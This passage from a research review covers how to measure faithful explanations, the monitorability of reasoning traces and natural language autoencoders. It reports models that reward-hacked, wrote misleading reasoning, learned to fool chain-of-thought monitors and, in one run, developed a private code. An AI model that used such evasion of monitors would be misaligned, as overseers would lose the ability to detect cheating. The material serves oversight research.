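A model could achieve this without any access to how it reached its answer. If "blue" contradicts "black", anyone who reads the two sentences can tell that the word matters, and the model can infer the same from the text when it writes its explanation. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2025 paper. They found that larger and more accurate models scored higher on every metric in the paper, but on ordinary tasks an accurate model's reasons probably resemble human reasons. A model trained to write plausible explanations would then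 seem faithful. Consistent with this, models that only imitated human explanations scored about as well as models trained to follow instructions. The datasets contain few cases where the real reason is one that people would reject, and those cases matter most for oversight.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, include a control for this problem. They also criticise the earlier tests because random insertions produce unnatural text and editing one concept at a time misses how concepts combine. Instead of searching for mentions, they measure whether an explanation helps another language model, the predictor, to guess the first model's answer to a similar question. The similar questions come from real records, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two features. Their score is

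NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₁ is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation and A₀ its accuracy without it. NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30 = 33%. When A₀ is close to 1, a small change in accuracy becomes a large change in NSG, so the score is imprecise for models that are easy to predict.

For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, NSG was between 11% and 37%. As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model that had behaved the same way on the question. The models' own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to themselves. This comparison is better evidence than a correlation with mentions, because both explainers had the same text. But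 a model may also be repeating stored facts about its own tendencies, as Morris and Plunkett warned.

In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model used as a predictor can answer without using the explanation. Subtracting A₀ prevents such a predictor from raising the score, but a good explanation will still look uninformative if the predictor ignores it.

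A researcher has to measure or change something inside the network to test whether an explanation reflects the computation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching to estimate which internal components affect the answer and which affect the explanation, then scores how well the two sets of effects agree. The method resembles Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of choosing and reporting in the previous section. It is closer to what "faithful" seems to mean, though an explanation can depend on the same components as the answer and still describe them incorrectly.

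### Whether the measures agree

The counterfactual test remains in use despite its flaws. For example, the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* applies it to explanations on three datasets. A study's choice of measure matters more because different measures often give different results.

Results differ on whether larger models are more faithful. Siegel and colleagues found that they are, while Matton and colleagues' scores suggest the opposite. Mayne and colleagues found a clear rise in faithfulness with size within the Qwen 3 family but none among proprietary models. These findings may be compatible, since the studies cover different models and tasks. Mayne and colleagues suggest that faithfulness improves with size only up to a modest level of ability.

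*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) compared two measures on the same explanations, using four models and six datasets. The first averages three checks, such as whether the model's answer changes when it rewrites the explanation to support another answer. The second tests whether the model changes its answer when shown, in a new session, a version of the explanation minimally edited to support another answer. If it does, the original explanation counts as faithful. The measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations.

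That figure is hard to interpret without the share of explanations that each measure classifies as faithful. The first measure gives a score, and Dhaini and colleagues labelled the top quarter on each dataset as faithful. If the second measure classified half of the explanations as faithful, two unrelated measures would disagree on 50% of them. If it classified three quarters as faithful, the measures would disagree on at least 50%, even if those three quarters included every explanation that the first measure classified as faithful. The direction of disagreement was consistent within each dataset, which suggests that the difference in these shares explains part of the disagreement.

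The choice of measure still had practical consequences when Dhaini and colleagues used each one to select example explanations for prompts. On grade-school maths problems, selecting the most faithful examples by the first measure lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 0.06 compared with random selection, while using the second lowered it by 0.41. They conclude that no single measure should count as the ground truth. Closely related measures agree better. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of reasoning written before the answer, three variants of one metric had pairwise correlations of at least 0.67.

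Agreement alone can't show that a measure is right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested measures on models whose reasons they had tried to control. They edited one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. For that copy, a good measure should score it higher than "she is a lawyer". The study reports how often each measure did so, where chance is 0.5.

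No measure was significantly better than chance in all eight combinations of task and model, and the best measure varied. Continuous scores did far better than yes/no scores. The counterfactual test scored 0.000 throughout, but this probably reflects the treatment of ties. Under the study's own definition, a tie counts as 0.5, so a test that always gave both explanations the same score would get 0.5. A score of zero would mean that the test scored the wrong explanation higher in every pair, which is hard to believe of a test that usually ties. If the calculation counted ties as zero instead, the reported advantage of continuous scores is much too large.

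The edits were also unreliable in one of the four tasks, analogies between capitals and countries, where the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs. This task produced both the highest and the lowest score for CC-SHAP, a measure that compares how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation. On explanations that follow the answer, it scored 0.898 for one model and 0.345 for the other.

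## Measures adopted for reasoning traces and descriptions of activations

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The model reads this trace while producing the answer, so the trace can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Early measures tested whether the answer depends on the trace. Later ones test how much a reader can learn from it, because developers want to read traces to catch misbehaviour. Researchers now also train models to describe activations in ordinary language, and scoring those descriptions raises similar problems.

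### Truncation and corruption

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether a model's answer changed when its reasoning trace was edited. The truncation test cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. The corruption test inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. Both tests treat coupling as how much the answer causally depends on the written text. The answer often stayed the same, although this varied a lot between tasks.

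An answer that stays the same when researchers truncate the trace or insert a mistake is hard to interpret. The model may have reached the answer before writing anything, but it may also have completed the truncated argument internally, or corrected the inserted mistake, in which case it did use the trace. A changed answer doesn't show that the trace gives the model's real reasons, because a model that tends to agree with its user could write a misleading argument for the user's view and then base its answer on that argument.

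### Mentioning a hint

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether reasoning traces mention a known influence on the model's answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. When the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, they checked whether the trace acknowledged using it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

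Some switches happen by chance, because a model that samples its answers doesn't always give the same one. Chen and colleagues estimated how many from the switches to options that the hint did not favour. Let p be the rate of switches to the hinted option, q the rate of switches to any other option, and n the number of options. If chance switches spread evenly, q/(n − 2) of them land on each option, including the hinted one. The share of hinted switches that the hint really caused is then

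α = 1 − q / [(n − 2)p],

and the corrected score is the raw mention rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that with five options p is 20% and q is 12%. Chance then accounts for 4 of the 20 percentage points, so α is 0.8, and a raw mention rate of 20% becomes 25%.

The even spread is a strong assumption. A model that is uncertain between two plausible options will switch between them more often than to the others, so the correction will be too small if the hint points to one of those two.

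Here coupling means that an input changed the answer and is acknowledged in the trace as having done so. This is close to the counterfactual test for explanations and has the same weakness, because a model would get a perfect score if its traces listed every hint as used.

### Information between the trace and the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a monitor, a second language model that reads the trace Z and predicts some attribute Y of the output O, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They measure the coupling between the trace and the output by the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt.

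Conditional mutual information was useless for probe scores because the text determines the activations, so conditioning on the text leaves nothing to measure. But the model samples its reasoning traces, so one prompt can lead to many traces, and I(O; Z | X) measures how well the differences between traces predict the differences between outputs.

Anwar and colleagues define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. They prove that

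0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with information in nats. For a yes/no attribute, δ can never exceed 0.5, because guessing the likelier answer is right at least half the time. The bound therefore rules something out only if the information is below 0.125 nats. At 0.02 nats, it still allows an uplift of 20 percentage points.

The bound involves the attribute Y, while the coupling involves the whole output O. Because Y depends only on the output and the prompt, the two are related by

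I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Suppose a model writes one of four equally likely programs, one for each combination of cheating or not and using a loop or recursion. If the trace reveals only whether the program cheats, I(O; Z | X) is 1 bit and the monitor is always right. I(O; Z | X) is also 1 bit if the trace reveals only whether the program uses a loop, but all of it is in the last term and doesn't help the monitor detect cheating. Information between trace and output is therefore necessary for uplift but not sufficient.

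This result qualifies the common argument that monitoring is reliable when a model needs to reason in writing to solve a task. If the model needs the trace, I(O; Z | X) is above zero, but the trace may still not reveal the attribute of interest.

Real monitors also perform worse than the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues divide this shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the error in predicting the output from the trace, and the elicitation error is the error in judging the attribute once the output is known. They expect elicitation error to be the larger part for current models, which are not good at hiding messages in their reasoning. If a model does use a code, a copy of that model is the best monitor because it has no information gap.

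I(O; Z | X) can't exceed the uncertainty about the output given the prompt. If a model cheats in exactly the same way every time it sees a certain prompt, the information is zero for that prompt, even if the plan appears in every trace. The best prompt-only monitor would already predict the cheating, but a real monitor might detect it only from the trace.

The theory also requires Y to be a property of the output. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes such properties from influence (why the model gave an answer) and process (which steps it took). Whether a model followed a hint is a question of influence, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to properties of the computation.

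### A sixteen-sample estimate

To estimate the information, Anwar and colleagues sample 16 traces and outputs for each prompt. They then calculate how probable each output is after its own trace and after each of the 16 traces:

Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log [(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x)],

where π is the model's probability. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is 0.097 and the estimate is log(0.8/0.097) = 2.1 nats. If it has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the estimate is zero.

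This is a form of InfoNCE with 16 candidates, so the estimate can't exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats. Anwar and colleagues also divide by the length of the output so that the model gains nothing by writing longer ones. This lowers the ceiling for a 100-token program to 0.028 nats per token, so estimates for short answers and long programs are not comparable.

### Training on the estimate

The estimate can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score highly. Anwar and colleagues tested this in three settings that each allowed the model to cheat:

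- In MBPP, a set of programming problems, code passed if it worked on two visible tests, even if it failed a hidden third one.
- In BigMath, any negative number counted as correct.
- In Lean4, the model had to translate mathematical statements into a formal language, and an empty statement passed if it compiled.

In BigMath and Lean4, rewarding only the task was enough to make the traces misleading. The model wrote what looked like honest reasoning and then cheated in the output, and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. Also rewarding traces that the monitor judged honest made this worse in all three settings. In MBPP, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

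Adding the information reward kept the monitor accurate. The model stopped cheating in MBPP, never started in BigMath, and cheated less in Lean4. In MBPP and BigMath, the monitor's final accuracy was close to what Anwar and colleagues achieved by rewarding traces that led the monitor to the correct verdict. Rewarding correct verdicts requires knowing which outputs cheat.

They also had another model rate the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely the trace contains the reasoning behind the answer. Legibility was at least 3.9 throughout, so it could not distinguish honest traces from misleading ones. Coverage varied more:

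| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In BigMath, the monitor reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate. A rating of how complete a trace looks, such as coverage, can evidently rise while the trace becomes more misleading.

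Under the task and monitor rewards, the Spearman correlation between the information estimate and the monitor's accuracy over training was 0.93 in MBPP, 0.87 in BigMath and −0.10 in Lean4. Both quantities fell during training in all three settings, and a shared trend can produce a correlation by itself. With the information reward, the correlations in MBPP and BigMath dropped to 0.35 and 0.04. Anwar and colleagues take this to mean that monitoring no longer leads to obfuscation. The correlations may also have dropped because both quantities now stay high, which restricts their range. The levels of monitor accuracy and cheating are better evidence for the method than these correlations.

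### Copying and private codes

A model might copy its answer into the trace to raise the estimate. To encourage this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, on science questions with prompts that described the reward. Telling the model that the grader rewards predictable answers raised the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate from 0.051 to 0.064. They consider the estimate's increase unimportant, though it is about a quarter. Copying helps little when other traces lead to the same answer, because the estimate compares an output's probability across traces.

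Private codes are a more serious problem. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so a trace counts as informative if the model can decode it, whether or not anyone else can. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B for solving simple equations while leading the monitor to predict that the model would fail.

Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its traces. The monitor rejected nearly all of them, although the model still solved almost 60% of the equations. In one of the five runs with the information reward, the model stopped fooling the monitor and wrote out every step. In three others, the traces had some missing steps, or had mistakes that did not carry over into the answers. In the last run, the model developed an unreadable code. This run had by far the highest information estimate of all the runs, but the model fooled the monitor and mostly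 failed the task.

That run also used a different prompt telling the monitor to accept incomplete reasoning, so leaving out steps no longer worked. It is a single run of a small model, but it clearly shows the statistic rising as the trace becomes useless to a reader. Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the probabilities with the monitor instead of the model, since a code the monitor can't read would give it no information.

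A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), instead penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given trace. The model can then write different traces, but it is penalised for giving old words new meanings. The paper also concentrates the reward on the least informative traces, so the model can't raise its average by improving traces that are already clear.

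They applied this to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating. A monitor given only the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating programs before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Training the model to write traces about as long as the new ones raised detection only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain.

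### Scoring the monitor's predictions

Researchers can avoid the problem of private codes by measuring how well a monitor predicts a specified property of a model's behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as this ability. A code that the monitor can't read won't help it predict anything, however much information the code contains.

The tests cover influence, process and properties of the outcome. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes how six of them work. The monitor sees the trace and some context, but not the final answer. It might have to determine whether a hint influenced the model, which theorems the model applied, or whether the model will claim to have finished a task it could not complete.

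Accuracy would be a poor score for such predictions. If 5% of outputs involve cheating, a monitor that never reports any is right 95% of the time. Guan and colleagues use a metric called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR).

TPR is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and FPR is how often it flags cases that don't. A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

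For the monitor in the follow-up study by Anwar and colleagues, g-mean² would be 0.374 × 0.961 = 0.36 with the penalty and 0.545 × 0.799 = 0.44 without it. The version without the penalty scores higher even though it raises five times as many false alarms. If one program in a hundred cheats, about 9% of the programs flagged with the penalty would be real cases, compared with 3% without it. Like F-AUROC, g-mean² does not depend on how common the property is, so results are comparable across datasets, but the score does not reflect this difference in the share of flagged programs that are real cases. It is best to also report the two rates that are multiplied to get g-mean².

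Influence is harder to score than the other properties because answers also change by chance, as in the hint test. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan et al., 2026) adds a filter that makes estimates of influence less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

They found that monitors that read traces do better than monitors that see only actions, that longer traces are usually easier to monitor, and that leading models are mostly but not perfectly monitorable. Each score depends on both the model that writes the trace and the monitor that reads it. A low score can mean that the trace lacks the information or that the monitor failed to use it, so it is useful to check with a stronger monitor.

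Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measure monitorability indirectly in two ways. The first measure is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, since a model that can do this can leave its reasoning out of the trace. The second is controllability, the model's ability to change its trace when told to, which it might also use to hide something. Reasoning without a trace improved with better text prediction in base models and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that monitoring traces will become harder as models improve.

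It is unclear how good a proxy controllability is for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* correlated the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the monitoring test. With 12 models, a Spearman correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so some of this variation could be due to chance.

### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

A reasoning trace is text that the model itself writes, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description of a single activation vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) builds an NLA from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. The reconstructor receives only those phrases and outputs an estimate of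 the activation.

Nobody knows what an activation "really" encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives this as the reason for judging a description by how accurately the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. This is R² for vectors. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect recovery gives 1.

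Fraction of variance explained (FVE) weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If a wellbeing direction accounts for 1% of the variance, omitting wellbeing from the description lowers FVE by only 0.01. A high FVE is therefore not evidence that the description captures any particular state.

The score also doesn't require readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser to imitate Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. During later training, they penalise it for departing from that style.

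Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the FVE was about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also led to findings that the developers could check in other ways. At the end of the first line of a couplet, the description indicated that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The developers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two. Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian. This led the developers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

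### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. In their example, a description lists apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that leads to the same reconstruction, would not lower the score.

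In the extreme case, the verbaliser and reconstructor could learn a private code that gives each word a different meaning from its usual one. The FVE would then be high, but the text would be nonsense to a human. Anwar and colleagues' estimate has the same weakness, because the model that writes the trace also decodes it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on an NLA that initially produced implausible claims. After training, its FVE was 0.68, close to a standard NLA's 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's. This is good evidence that reconstruction does little to remove false claims. But 7.6% is also very low, and nobody had validated the judge, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often descriptions are wrong in general.

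The developers acknowledge that the objective permits unreadable codes, but when they tested for hidden messages by paraphrasing the descriptions, they found little sign of any. They also report that the descriptions contain invented details, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of these does not fall with training. The developers therefore advise users to look for recurring themes, treat individual claims as hypotheses and test them by other methods.

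They have some evidence that the score favours true claims. Deleting a single true claim about the input text worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score depends on closeness rather than truth. The test is inconclusive because the trends were noisy and none of the deleted claims concerned what the activation does.

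The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the developers' advice is practical. Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where the descriptions would be most valuable. For example, the developers compared descriptions with signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Steering and more realistic prompts changed the descriptions as expected, but a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would have produced the same changes.

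Šekrst and Geld propose extending the "rabbit" experiment into a routine check. A researcher would edit one claim in a description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the score is no evidence for that claim. Otherwise, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and test whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Steering has its own problems, but a false claim could fail this test, whereas it may not affect the reconstruction score.

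Another option is to score descriptions by what an auditor can learn from them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, test whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose a fabrication that the model did not admit. Performance improved on every test early in training, but could later get worse on some.
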